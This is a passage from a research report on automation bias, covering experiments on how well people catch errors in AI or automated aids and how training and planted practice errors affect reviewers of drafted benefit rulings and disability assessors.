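If missing knowledge is the obstacle, professionals should do better than lay people. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. According to earlier research, effective praise recognises specific effort and doesn't just say "good job". Two senior tutors set the reference answers, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. Participants did part of the task alone and the rest with GPT-4's judgments, which the researchers had arranged to be right 80% of the time.

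On the items where the AI was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and lay participants 74.4%. Those averages include the round without AI. Without that round, the figures are about 70% and 80%, so the tutors resisted bad advice somewhat better. But they also rejected more of the good advice, and their overall accuracy was lower, at 71.2% against 74.7%. From the published averages one can work out both rates for the rounds with AI:

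| | Tutors | Lay participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected wrong AI advice | 30% | 20% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 18% | 11% |
| d′ | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Sensitivity was practically the same in both groups, but the tutors had a lower threshold for overruling the AI. This is weak evidence that expertise in general doesn't help people catch AI errors, because the tutors were 22 years old on average and, without AI, judged the praise no better than the lay participants did. Everyone had also completed a short module on effective praise before starting.

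Radiologists gained more from experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they gave the correct rating 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% of the time, respectively.

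The very experienced readers therefore rejected far more of the wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the right ones, as one would expect if experience had raised their sensitivity. They still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The sample was small, and the first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system.

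Experts may be most vulnerable to wrong advice when it comes with evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer differed from their own, physicians adopted 34% of its correct answers and resisted 92% of its incorrect ones if it cited no source that supported its answer. If it cited a supporting source, they adopted 77% of the correct answers but resisted only 35% of the incorrect ones.

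Both changes suggest a higher threshold for rejecting the model's advice. They don't give an estimate of sensitivity, because the two rates come from different sets of cases. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, so the supported answers may also have been more convincing in other ways. The result is still a concern for anyone who reviews drafted rulings, which usually cite the law. If the citation is wrong, as it sometimes was in Nevada's tests, a referee can discover the error only by knowing the provision or looking it up.

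## Practice on known errors

Most participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments knew that their AI made mistakes, and many still followed it. Practice on known errors does more than warn trainees that the system can be wrong. They work with it as usual, come across a case it gets wrong, decide whether to accept its output, and learn straight away whether that decision was right. This shows them what the system's errors look like and what happens when someone doesn't check.

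### Missed alarms in a simulated space capsule

Some of the most direct evidence comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system runs by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Students can check the diagnosis by opening gauges and graphs, which close after ten seconds. Like a reviewer with a drafted ruling and a case file, they have a finished answer and can look up the evidence.

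Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used this simulation to compare practice with a warning. They told all 24 students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. Half the students then trained with an aid that detected all ten faults. The other half trained with an aid that missed two of the ten. These students had to write down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and misdiagnosed the final fault.

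| | Warning only | Warning and practice on missed faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Students who missed the next fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

Practice made students look at the system more often while the aid was silent, and most of them caught the first fault the aid missed. The groups had only about a dozen students each, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between groups on that first missed fault is statistically significant.

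The same practice did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. About 74% of the students accepted the false diagnosis at the end of the test, in almost equal numbers from both groups. Before accepting a diagnosis, students opened about 60% of the readings relevant to it, whether or not they had practised.

In an earlier experiment with the reverse design, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, the Berlin group had the aid give some students wrong diagnoses during training and only told others that it might fail. Students who had this practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look at the system more often when no alarm was showing. The effect on commission errors is less certain. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is five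 of 24 people, too few for a firm conclusion about whether practice prevented such errors.

Together, the two experiments suggest that practice on either commission errors or omission errors doesn't protect against the other type. A reviewer who has practised on drafts that cite the wrong provision may check citations carefully but still not look for a doctor's letter that the software never read. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of the system and the ways each can fail.

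The students who had only been warned caught up after the first fault they missed, so they seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training. An undetected fault in the capsule soon drives the oxygen or pressure out of range, but a wrongly signed refusal looks the same as a correct one, and the error may go unnoticed unless the claimant appeals. Reviewers without practice may therefore never have the experience that let the warned students catch up.

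### One wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues tested whether a single failure of the aid reduces commission errors. They trained 88 engineering students on the same simulation and told them explicitly to check the aid's diagnoses. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave all of them a wrong one.

Nine (20.4%) of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two (4.5%) of the 44 who had. The failure happened during the session, not in a training course, but it worked as practice because the simulation shows the result of every repair. The warning light turns green if the repair is right; otherwise it stays red and the student has to control the system by hand.

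Among the students who went through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced an early failure of the aid opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. After the failure, the first group's trust in the aid dropped sharply, then slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed at the higher level. This is encouraging for training, since a reviewer could come to trust good software again and still keep checking it. But the session lasted only about two hours, and a reviewer would have to keep up the habit for months.

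The difference in commission errors is based on only 11 mistakes in total. It also covers only wrong diagnoses, so by itself it can't show whether practice improved sensitivity or just made students more willing to disagree. More checking probably did improve sensitivity in this task, because the readings always clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis. In another experiment with the simulation, students whose aid was right diagnosed practically every fault correctly, so needless disagreement seems to have been rare.

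Practice on failures seems to reduce automation bias, at least for the kind of failure practised, but not to remove it. Two of the 44 students with an early failure still accepted the wrong diagnosis, and in the missed-alarm experiment 18% of the trained students still missed the fault. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That seems to conflict with these results, but the two are compatible if "prevent" means eliminate.

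### Looking without seeing

A reviewer can accept a wrong draft with or without opening the evidence. Manzey and colleagues therefore recorded which readings each student opened. In their larger experiment, they also stopped the simulation right after the student responded to the last diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown.

Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Another four had opened them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The remaining student had opened the readings and remembered that they contradicted the diagnosis, but he followed the aid anyway and couldn't clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected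 the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had opened.

Their smaller experiment suggests that looking at the right information without taking it in can be even more common. In it, 42 students had an aid and 14 did not. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 accepted it. All but one of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The experimenters had warned everyone to check, and 11 of the 18 who went wrong had done so, opening every reading they needed. These 11 spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit.

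Incomplete checking is the problem that practice on known errors can most plausibly reduce. Such practice increased the share of necessary readings that students opened. A reviewer who learns that she missed a mistake because she didn't open the payslip knows to open it next time.

Looking without seeing is harder to correct with training, since a reviewer who opened the payslip may believe she has already done what the training asks. Feedback would have to show her that she opened the document and missed the figure. An exercise could also require her to write down the wage from the payslip before she sees the wage in the draft. She would then have to read the figure herself and could compare it with the software's. The capsule experiments did not test this exercise, so its value is a guess. Their results are still a reason not to treat a log of opened documents as proof of review.

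A reviewer who sees the contradiction but sides with the software makes an error of judgment. Only one of the 11 students in the larger experiment did this, but their gauges were unambiguous. The error may be more common with drafted rulings, which can include a fluent argument for dismissing a document that contradicts them. The physicians in the previous section resisted far fewer wrong answers when the language model cited a supporting source. To correct this kind of mistake, an instructor would have to explain why the document outweighs the draft's argument, because telling the trainee that the answer was wrong may not be enough.

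### Long practice without answers

Practice doesn't help much if nobody tells trainees which answers they got wrong. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested officers at the Sydney Passport Office, who compared faces with photographs every working day and had done so for more than eight years on average. The officers had no software recommendation to check, so in this test they were adjudicators rather than reviewers.

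Students approached thirty officers at their desks with an identity card. The number on the card called up a photograph, which showed either the student or someone of the same sex who looked similar. The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs and rejected 6% of the valid ones. Officers with longer service did no better. The test was easier in some ways than detecting real fraud, because the photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had chosen the lookalikes from a small and varied group of students.

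In a follow-up with pairs of photographs, 27 officers were about as accurate overall as 38 university students but took longer to decide. On a standard face-matching test, officers scored 79.2% and the general population 81.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Nearly all the officers had taken a short course that taught them to break a face into parts and compare each part. White and colleagues conclude that this training did not improve accuracy, and say that an earlier evaluation of feature-comparison courses was similarly disappointing. The study did not randomly assign officers to the course, so it can't rule out a small benefit. But the course can't have helped much, because the officers were no more accurate than untrained students.

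White and colleagues think officers don't improve with experience because they lack feedback. An officer who accepts a fraudulent photograph rarely finds out. They see more promise in training that tells people after each comparison whether they were right, though they describe the gains as modest. Selecting staff has more potential, in their view, because some officers got every answer right while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing gives 50%.

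Later research tested passport officers as reviewers. Identity Week's *study finds super recognisers work better with face recognition tools* reports an experiment in which participants had to decide whether a person was on a list of possible matches returned by face-recognition software. Officers who used the software in their daily work made errors 50% of the time, the same as students. Highly trained and experienced facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, but were still wrong about 30% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how much of the examiners' advantage came from training and how much from aptitude.

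Aptitude may matter less for benefit claims, where the reviewer applies teachable rules. Missing feedback is a problem in both jobs. A reviewer can sign thousands of drafts without learning which were wrong, so years of experience are not evidence of skill at catching errors.

### Why people miss rare errors

About half of the photographs in the Sydney desk test were fraudulent. Almost none are at a real passport counter, and this rarity probably makes officers worse at catching the fraudulent ones. In visual search experiments, people looking for a target in cluttered images missed a larger share of targets when few images contained one.

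Declining vigilance, which the EDPS warns about, is part of the explanation, but even a fully attentive reviewer has a reason to flag less when errors are rare. The same odd-looking sentence in a draft is more likely to be a harmless oddity if 99% of drafts are correct than if half are. Signal detection theory gives the threshold that does the least total harm:

c = ln[(share correct ÷ share wrong) × (harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a missed error)] ÷ d′

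Here ln is the natural logarithm and d′ is the reviewer's sensitivity. Take the reviewer from the earlier example who had completed the skill course and had a d′ of 1.81. Suppose she regards a false alarm and a missed error as equally bad and sets her threshold perfectly. Her results then depend heavily on how often the software is wrong:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Best c | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
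| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 82% | 18% |
| 10% | 1.22 | 38% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 2.54 | 5% | 0.03% |

Her skill is the same in every row. When one decision in a hundred is wrong, she misses 95% of the errors because she is trying to be right as often as possible. Real reviewers don't calculate their thresholds, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect and don't predict anyone's performance. They show how reviewers could catch a smaller share of the remaining errors after an agency improves its software.

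Telling reviewers how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm also helps them catch more errors, even without practice, as long as the agency means it and gives them time to deal with the extra false alarms. Under the formula, if a missed error does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold at a 10% error rate falls from 1.22 to zero, and the detection rate rises from 38% to 82%.

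A short period of practice with frequent errors can lower a reviewer's threshold for flagging. Suppose she spends half an hour on drafts of which half are wrong, and learns the answer after each one. She finds that her flags are often right, so she flags more readily and her threshold moves towards zero. If she keeps that threshold when she returns to a queue of 1,000 decisions with 100 errors, she catches 82 of the errors instead of 38, but also raises about 165 false alarms instead of 15. The practice has made her more suspicious but no better at telling wrong drafts from right ones, unless the answers also taught her something about the errors.

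The new threshold may not last. Back in the queue, the reviewer sees mostly correct drafts and takes each false alarm as a sign that she is flagging too much. The capsule students kept up their checking through 20 correct diagnoses, but a benefit reviewer may see several hundred correct drafts between two errors. An agency would probably have to repeat the burst regularly, or mix known errors into the daily work as baggage screening does with fictional weapons. Screeners then see threats more often, and immediate feedback corrects those who have stopped looking carefully.

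### Teaching where the software fails

An instructor can also explain the pattern behind the errors, with either a set of examples or a rule such as "the software often misses handwritten letters". Reviewers can use a rule about a particular system to identify the files that need the most suspicion, whereas the passport officers' course taught a general way of looking.

Suppose 200 of the same 1,000 decisions have a handwritten letter in the file, and 60 of those are wrong, compared with only 40 of the other 800. A reviewer who doesn't know this pattern treats all the files alike and, at the best threshold for a 10% error rate, catches 38 errors with about 15 false alarms. If she knows the pattern, she can flag files with a letter on weaker evidence than files without one. With the best threshold for each group, she catches 49 errors with about 16 false alarms, even though she is no better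 at judging any individual file.

Her detection rate on the files without a letter falls from 38% to 23%. This is a sensible trade while the rule is true. But if an update teaches the software to read handwriting and introduces a new fault elsewhere, following the rule will lead her to focus on the wrong files. Examples can become outdated too, and a trainee can draw the wrong lesson from them. Someone who sees three failures involving handwritten letters from doctors may look out for doctors' letters instead of handwriting. It seems best to state the rule, let trainees practise on cases that do and don't fit it, and test them on new cases.

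For this to work, the trainee must also be able to recognise the error once she has found the right file. In the emissions experiment described in the previous section, people missed most of the errors that required applying the accounting rules, even with the rules on the screen. The capsule students had all learned to diagnose every fault by hand before they worked with the aid. Practice on errors may depend heavily on that earlier training, because a reviewer who can't decide a good-cause case alone will learn little from hearing that the draft got it wrong.

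### Planting errors in a benefit queue

In a benefit queue, seeded cases with immediate feedback would give reviewers practice and measure how many errors they catch. The agency first needs a collection of errors the software actually makes, which it can draw from quality review, successful appeals and tests on old cases. Invented errors are easier to produce, but reviewers might learn to spot the inventor's habits. The collection should include both omissions and wrong statements, because practice on one kind of error did little to help the capsule students with the other. The agency also has to update the collection when the software changes.

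Competent officials must agree that each planted error is an error, as they would with a draft that applies a repealed rule. If the low but defensible rating for a bad back in the earlier example were planted as an error, reviewers would be penalized for a reasonable judgment. Planted errors therefore can't cover much of the hardest part of disability work.

The agency also needs seeded cases in which the draft is known to be correct. If reviewers get immediate feedback only when they miss a planted error, they never find out about their false alarms, so they have reason to lower their threshold for flagging. Adding correct cases lets reviewers learn from false alarms too, and lets the agency estimate the rates of both misses and false alarms.

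Measuring a reviewer's detection rate with planted errors takes considerable time. A reviewer might handle 2,000 real drafts a year, at 20 minutes each. Measuring that reviewer's detection rate with a margin of about 10 percentage points requires 100 planted errors. Adding 100 correct cases makes 200 extra reviews, which take about 67 hours, or close to two working weeks. With only ten planted errors a year, the margin grows to about 31 points, which is too wide for judging individuals, though an office with many reviewers could pool the results to estimate its overall detection rate.

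Part of the benefit comes from making errors less rare. Suppose 1% of the real drafts are wrong, so the reviewer would normally meet 20 errors a year. With the seeded cases she meets 120 in 2,200 drafts, or 5.5%. If she has a d′ of 1.81 and adjusts her threshold perfectly, her detection rate rises from 5% to 25%, so she catches five of the 20 real errors instead of one. She also raises about 13 false alarms instead of one at most. On these assumptions, the extra frequency alone hardly justifies 67 hours of work. For seeding to be worthwhile, most of its benefit must come from what reviewers learn about the errors, or from the agency finding out that its reviewers miss most of them.

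To protect claimants, the safest design is to plant errors in a case with an invented claimant or in a closed file with all identifying details removed. If such a case is processed as real, it could still trigger a payment or a letter, distort the published statistics, or end up among the examples developers use to improve the software. The agency can attach a hidden marker that the payment and mailing systems detect but the review screen doesn't show. Those systems should block any marked case, and someone should regularly check that every planted case has left the queue. If reviewers normally telephone employers or doctors, the agency also needs a way to answer their questions without involving a real employer or doctor.

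This design fails when the reviewer already knows the case. A Nevada appeals referee has sat through the hearing, so she would immediately notice a draft about a worker she has never met. To test her in normal work, the agency would have to plant an error in the draft of a real claim. The software would then have to intercept her signature, reveal the error and restore the original draft. If it crashed, the ruling would have to remain unissued. Once the original is restored, the referee should review it from the beginning, because it may contain a real mistake, and after finding or missing the planted error she may assume that the rest is sound. Even if the interception works perfectly, it delays the ruling for a claimant who may have no income. For such referees, an agency would do better to use closed cases in a separate practice session, even though they would know that they were practising.

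The choice of errors can harm claimants too. If most planted errors are payments that the agency should have refused, reviewers will learn to look for reasons to refuse real claims. The planted errors therefore need to include wrong refusals as well as wrong awards, and the agency should compare how often reviewers catch each.

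## Training disability assessors

Researchers in the Netherlands and Switzerland have tested training for physicians who assess disability claims. These physicians are adjudicators, so the studies can't show whether training helps reviewers catch a machine's errors. They are still useful because the participants did this work for a living, the claims were real or closely modelled on real ones, and the researchers measured what the physicians did afterwards. (Some German physicians do check other experts' reports, and *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* describes a three-day course for them. But its measure of success was whether the checkers agreed with each other, not whether they found the faulty reports.)

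Agencies have good reason to want such training, because the result for a claimant who sees only one psychiatrist depends heavily on which one it is. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which psychiatrists assessed an invented claimant with recurrent depression. All of them had the same medical history and watched the same staged interview. Eight found no impairment, ten found partial impairment, and four found that the claimant could not work at all.

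### One day on a depression guideline

A Dutch worker who has been on sick leave for two years can claim a disability benefit. An insurance physician interviews the worker and records any work limitations on a standard form. A labour expert then looks for jobs the worker could still do, and the benefit depends on how much less those jobs pay than the worker's old job. The benefit therefore depends largely on the limitations the physician records.

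*An implementation strategy to improve the guideline adherence of insurance physicians* (Zwerver, Schellart and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial of a one-day course on the Dutch guideline for assessing people with depression. Twenty-one insurance physicians took the course, and 19 were instead trained in motivational interviewing, a counselling technique. Before the training, each physician watched two videos of an assessment interview, with an actor playing the claimant, and wrote a report on each. Afterwards they did the same with two new videos. The whole trial took place within two weeks.

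The course was mostly practice. The physicians received a summary of the guideline, checklists and a depression rating scale, tried them out on another video in small groups, and presented their findings. The trainer commented on the findings and showed the physicians how to write out the argument behind a conclusion. The trainer was thus giving process feedback on the kind of report the researchers would later score.

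Pairs of senior physicians scored the reports without knowing who had taken the course. They looked at six points, including whether the diagnosis met the official criteria and whether the work limitations followed from the severity of the depression.

| | Trained: before | Trained: after | Untrained: before | Untrained: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores judged adequate | 51% | 71% | 48% | 43% |
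| Knowledge test (out of 10) | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

That is a large effect for one day of training, and the trained physicians did better than the others on each of the six points. The knowledge test had ten true-or-false statements, so guessing would get about five right. Before the course, the physicians scored only slightly higher than that, even though they had worked in insurance medicine for more than 15 years on average and regularly assessed people with depression. Like the Sydney passport officers, they were experienced but apparently hadn't learned much of what the experts wanted them to know.

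The gains may be smaller in an ordinary office. The physicians had volunteered, two of the researchers were trainers on the course, and nobody checked whether the gains lasted beyond the two weeks. The test was also easier than real work in one respect, because participants had to use the answers from an interview but didn't have to think of the right questions. The physician in each video had been told to conduct the interview exactly as the guideline says.

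The scores also measure the quality of the report more than the quality of the decision. The course material and the six points both came from the guideline, and one aim of the course was to teach physicians to write better-argued reports. A physician who already reached sound conclusions but explained them badly could have gone from inadequate to adequate just by explaining them better. Zwerver and colleagues describe adherence as a proxy for the quality of the assessment, but they didn't test how good a proxy it is.

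### More limitations on the form

The same physicians also filled in the form that determines the benefit. In *The influence of applying insurance medicine guidelines for depression on disability assessments*, Schellart, Zwerver and colleagues (2013) grouped the form's 106 items into four areas: working hours, autonomy, physical abilities and mental abilities. They asked whether trained physicians filled in the form more consistently.

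Before the course, inter-rater reliability was about 0.65 in both groups of physicians. Afterwards, it was 0.69 among trained physicians and 0.54 among untrained ones. The difference of 0.14 (from the unrounded figures) is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.35 to 0.68, so the course could have made reliability much better or much worse.

Schellart and colleagues nevertheless think that the training made the assessments more uniform, but the variances they publish don't support this. In their analysis, the variation that counts as real comes from differences between the four areas of the form, and the estimated variation between claimants is zero. A claimant with depression usually has many mental limitations and few physical ones. Physicians who all record that pattern will get a high coefficient, even if they can't tell a severely limited claimant from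 a mildly limited one.

The trained physicians recorded more limitations, which widened the differences between the areas and so raised the coefficient, but they did not end up closer to each other than the untrained physicians. The published variances give a standard error of measurement of 2.9 points for the trained group and 2.4 for the untrained group before the course, and 2.1 and 1.8 after it. The trained group was therefore slightly more spread out both times.

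The number of limitations is the more interesting result. A higher score on the form means more limitations, more severe ones, or both:

| Acted case | Group that took the course | Group that did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (before the course) | 14.5 | 12.1 |
| 2 (before the course) | 17.5 | 12.3 |
| 3 (after the course) | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| 4 (after the course) | 6.1 | 4.0 |

The difference is statistically significant in every case except the first. But the second case came before the course, so the physicians about to take it already recorded more limitations than the others. The gap averaged 3.8 points before the course and 4.8 after it. It grew much more in proportion, from about 30% to over 90%, because the later claimants scored lower overall. The course probably led physicians to record more limitations, but the trial can't show how many more.

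In the third case, all the physicians watched the same video, but 16 of the 20 trained physicians limited the claimant's working hours, compared with 6 of the 18 untrained ones. This difference can matter a lot to a claimant because a limit on hours strongly affects the final degree of disability.

The researchers compared the physicians' ratings with each other and not with a correct rating, so the results don't show which group was right. If the claimant in the third case really couldn't work full days, the course corrected a mistake that most untrained physicians made; otherwise, it taught physicians to make one. The results would also look the same if the trained physicians had merely become more willing to record limitations.

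Schellart and colleagues suggest that a physician who follows a guideline systematically gets a fuller picture of the claimant and so finds more limitations. That is plausible, but they also mention a study of depressed claimants in which a checklist led physicians to find *more* ability to work. The checklist covered abilities, while the guideline concentrates on limitations, so perhaps physicians find more of whatever they are prompted to look for.

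### Two Swiss studies and a year's delay

The Dutch course was mainly meant to get physicians to follow a guideline. In Switzerland, Kunz and colleagues wanted psychiatrists to reach more similar conclusions. Their two RELY studies ("reliable disability evaluation in psychiatry") used real disability benefit claimants. One psychiatrist interviewed each claimant, and three others watched a video of the interview. All four independently rated how much the claimant could still work, from 0 to 100%.

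The psychiatrists had learned a method called functional evaluation. Before the usual psychiatric examination, the interviewer asks about the claimant's last job, which tasks the claimant feels unable to do, and which health complaints get in the way. Each psychiatrist then rates a list of capacities, such as endurance and flexibility, and uses those ratings to estimate the claimant's capacity for work as a percentage. The method was meant to link what psychiatrists hear about a claimant's symptoms to their decision about how much the claimant can work.

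In the first study, psychiatrists attended three training sessions. Administrative changes by the Swiss government then delayed the study, so the psychiatrists waited more than a year on average between training and rating anyone. The changes also ended plans for a randomised trial. The researchers instead ran a second study with twice the training hours, practice in applying the rating rules consistently, better descriptions of the alternative jobs, and a much shorter wait.

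| Capacity for alternative work | Short training, long delay | Intensive training, short delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychiatrists and claimants | 19 and 30 | 35 and 40 |
| Mean time from training to rating | 404 days | 41 days |
| Reliability | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Standard error of measurement | 24.6 points | 19.4 points |
| Pairs of ratings within 25 points | 61.6% | 73.6% |
| Claimants rated 0% by one psychiatrist and 100% by another | 5 | 0 |

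In the second study, psychiatrists judged fewer people fully able or fully unable to work, which helps explain why agreement rose and reliability did not. Psychiatrists who avoid the ends of a scale will agree more often, whatever they think of the claimant. Claimants still benefit if no one is found fully able to work by one psychiatrist and fully unable by another.

The improvement fell far short of what people in the field wanted. In a survey of over 600 Swiss psychiatrists, lawyers, judges and insurers, three-quarters of the psychiatrists said that two experts should differ by at most 25 points. Three-quarters of the lawyers, judges and insurers set the limit at 20 or less. For 95% of pairs to stay within those limits, the standard error would have to be no more than 9.0 or 7.2 points, respectively. After intensive training it was 19.4. With an error that large, two psychiatrists could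 rate the same claimant at 30% and 80% and still be within the range expected for 95% of pairs.

More practice in applying the same standard would probably not close this gap. Such practice should reduce differences in how strict psychiatrists generally are. For the claimants' last job, these differences accounted for 24% of the variation in the first study but only 7% in the second. For alternative work, they were small in both studies. Removing them entirely from the second study's figures lowers the standard error only from 19.4 to about 18 points. Most of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists being lenient about some claimants and strict about others.

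The comparison between the studies also needs care, because Kunz and colleagues did not randomly assign psychiatrists to the two kinds of training. Most of the psychiatrists and claimants in the second study were new. The amount of training and the delay changed at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the standard error runs from 0.6 to 9.7 points. Every psychiatrist had some training, so the studies don't show how an untrained group would have done.

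The psychiatrists noticed little of this. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their certainty in their judgments at 7.2 in the first study and 7.4 in the second. In ordinary practice, a psychiatrist who assesses someone alone cannot tell whether colleagues would have reached different answers.

### Whether the psychiatrists used the method

Poor agreement in the first study could mean that functional evaluation doesn't work, or that hardly anyone used it. In *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert Psychiatrists* (2020), von Allmen, Kedzia and colleagues examined the first hour of all 30 interviews to find out which. They divided the transcripts into about 40,000 short units and sorted these by topic.

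The psychiatrists asked many questions about past jobs but seldom asked the ones at the core of the method, which are whether the claimant could still do the old tasks, whether other work would be possible, and under what conditions. For each of these topics, the psychiatrists' median number of units of speech was zero. The closing summary, in which the psychiatrist checks that he or she has understood the claimant, was almost entirely missing. Yet when a colleague telephoned the 12 interviewers afterwards, ten said they had used the method, and nine said they were still using it in their practice.

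An agency that asked its staff whether they apply their training would have been badly misled here. It would also have wrongly blamed the interview technique for disagreement between people who mostly hadn't used it.

Psychiatrists agreed more closely on interviews that covered more of the required topics. When von Allmen and colleagues split the 30 interviews into halves by how many topics they covered, the standard error was 20.6 points for the fuller half and 28.1 for the other. A plausible reason is that all four psychiatrists relied on the same conversation, so if the interviewer never asked what the claimant could still do, each had to fill the gap with their own assumptions. But reliability was about 0.4 in both halves, so the fuller interviews didn't help psychiatrists tell more capable claimants from less capable ones.

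The interviewers may also have had good reason to ask some claimants more questions than others. Claimants in the fuller interviews were rated as having an average work capacity of 63%, compared with 46% for the rest. A psychiatrist who concludes from the file that someone is too ill to work may not see the point of asking about alternative jobs. The better agreement in the fuller interviews may therefore be due to differences between the claimants rather than to the extra questions.

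This analysis also casts some doubt on the improvement between the two Swiss studies. To save time, Kunz and colleagues reused 15 videos from the first study in the second, choosing those that best followed the interview method. Among psychiatrists with the short training and the long delay, the standard error for the fuller interviews was already 20.6 points, close to the second study's 19.4. The better agreement in the second study may therefore be partly due to the interviews the psychiatrists watched rather than their training.

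The psychiatrists may well have forgotten their training during the year's delay, which could explain the poor interviews. But they may also never have learned the material properly. The researchers can't tell which, because they did not formally evaluate the effect of the training. An agency could easily avoid this problem by testing people at the end of a course and again before they start the work.

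### Same limitations, different capacity to work

In the 2026 paper, Kunz and colleagues examined how psychiatrists translated claimants' limitations into a percentage of work capacity. They pooled the two studies, so the results can't show which training was better. Psychiatrists had rated 13 capacities from 0 (no limitation) to 4 (complete disability). Their estimates of work capacity ranged from 5% to 100% for claimants with an average score of 1 (mild limitation), and from 0% to 60% for those with an average of 2.

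The manual defines a mild limitation as one that does not affect work capacity, so Kunz and colleagues treat any work capacity figure below 100% for an average score of 1 as a user error. This seems too harsh, because the definition applies to each capacity, not to the average. A claimant with six moderate limitations, one mild one and six capacities without any limitation also averages exactly 1, and by the manual's definition the moderate ones reduce the ability to work. They answer a similar objection by saying that people with severe limitations in one or two areas almost always have others too, which pushes their average above 1, but this doesn't address a mixture of moderate limitations and none. Even so, such mixtures can hardly explain a range from 5% to 100%.

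The psychiatrists also disagreed in the ratings they made before estimating the percentage. When they rated the same claimant's capacities for alternative work, the reliability of the average score was only 0.26. The researchers had hoped for higher reliability on mental functions such as attention and memory, which are closer to a psychiatrist's expertise than the demands of a job are. Reliability for those functions was 0.46, about the same as for the final percentage.

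Kunz and colleagues think that insufficient training was the main cause, and they recommend more of it, with checks on whether people follow the method. They concede that they can't tell whether only the training was at fault or the instrument doesn't work. The question remains open after two studies and two rounds of further analysis, so an agency would be taking a risk if it simply bought more hours of the same course.

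### Training that reached real case files

Training is useful to an agency only if it improves routine files. The Dutch video trial measured reports that physicians wrote during a course, and the Swiss psychiatrists knew their interviews were being studied. Kok, Hoving and colleagues (2013) tested the effect on routine files in *A Clinically Integrated Post-Graduate Training Programme in Evidence-Based Medicine versus 'No Intervention'*, with 132 physicians at the Dutch benefits agency. The course taught them to look up research on questions such as a patient's prognosis, judge its quality and use it in their assessments. It took five days over six months, with homework on the physicians' own cases and feedback between sessions.

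The researchers randomly assigned 54 existing study groups of physicians to take the course or wait a year for it. Three months after the course ended, they collected all 1,680 disability reports that the participants had written in a two-week period. They scored each report on six criteria, such as whether it posed a clear question and used the evidence to support its conclusion, and counted it as evidence-based if it met at least three.

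By that standard, 16.7% of the trained physicians' reports were evidence-based, compared with 7.0% of the others', a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 15.9 percentage points). Five out of six of the trained physicians' reports still fell below the standard. Kok and colleagues reply that most claims are routine and don't need a literature search, which is fair, but they didn't measure how many of the reports that needed a search included one.

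Almost a quarter of the physicians supplied no reports, mostly because they had seen no patients in that period or were too busy. The result held under both pessimistic and optimistic assumptions about the missing reports, although the difference shrank to between six and seven points. The physicians also knew in advance that the researchers would ask for their reports. Those who took the course had access to a university's electronic library and the others did not, so an agency that paid for the course but not for library access might see a smaller effect.

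What the physicians learned seems to have lasted. On a test with a maximum of 212 points, the trained group scored 128 about a month after the course and 122 five months later, while the untrained group scored 95 and 93. This is encouraging after the Swiss experience, although this course was longer, used real cases, and included regular homework. The physicians knew more about using evidence, yet only about ten more of every hundred reports contained sufficient evidence.

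Joosen, van Beurden and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of a tailored implementation strategy to improve adherence to a guideline*, tried a different approach with 66 Dutch occupational physicians, who guide workers on sick leave back to their jobs but do not decide benefits. The workers in this study had mental health problems. Half of the physicians met in small groups eight times over a year. At each meeting they discussed what stopped them from following part of a guideline, agreed on a solution, and tried it at work before the next meeting.

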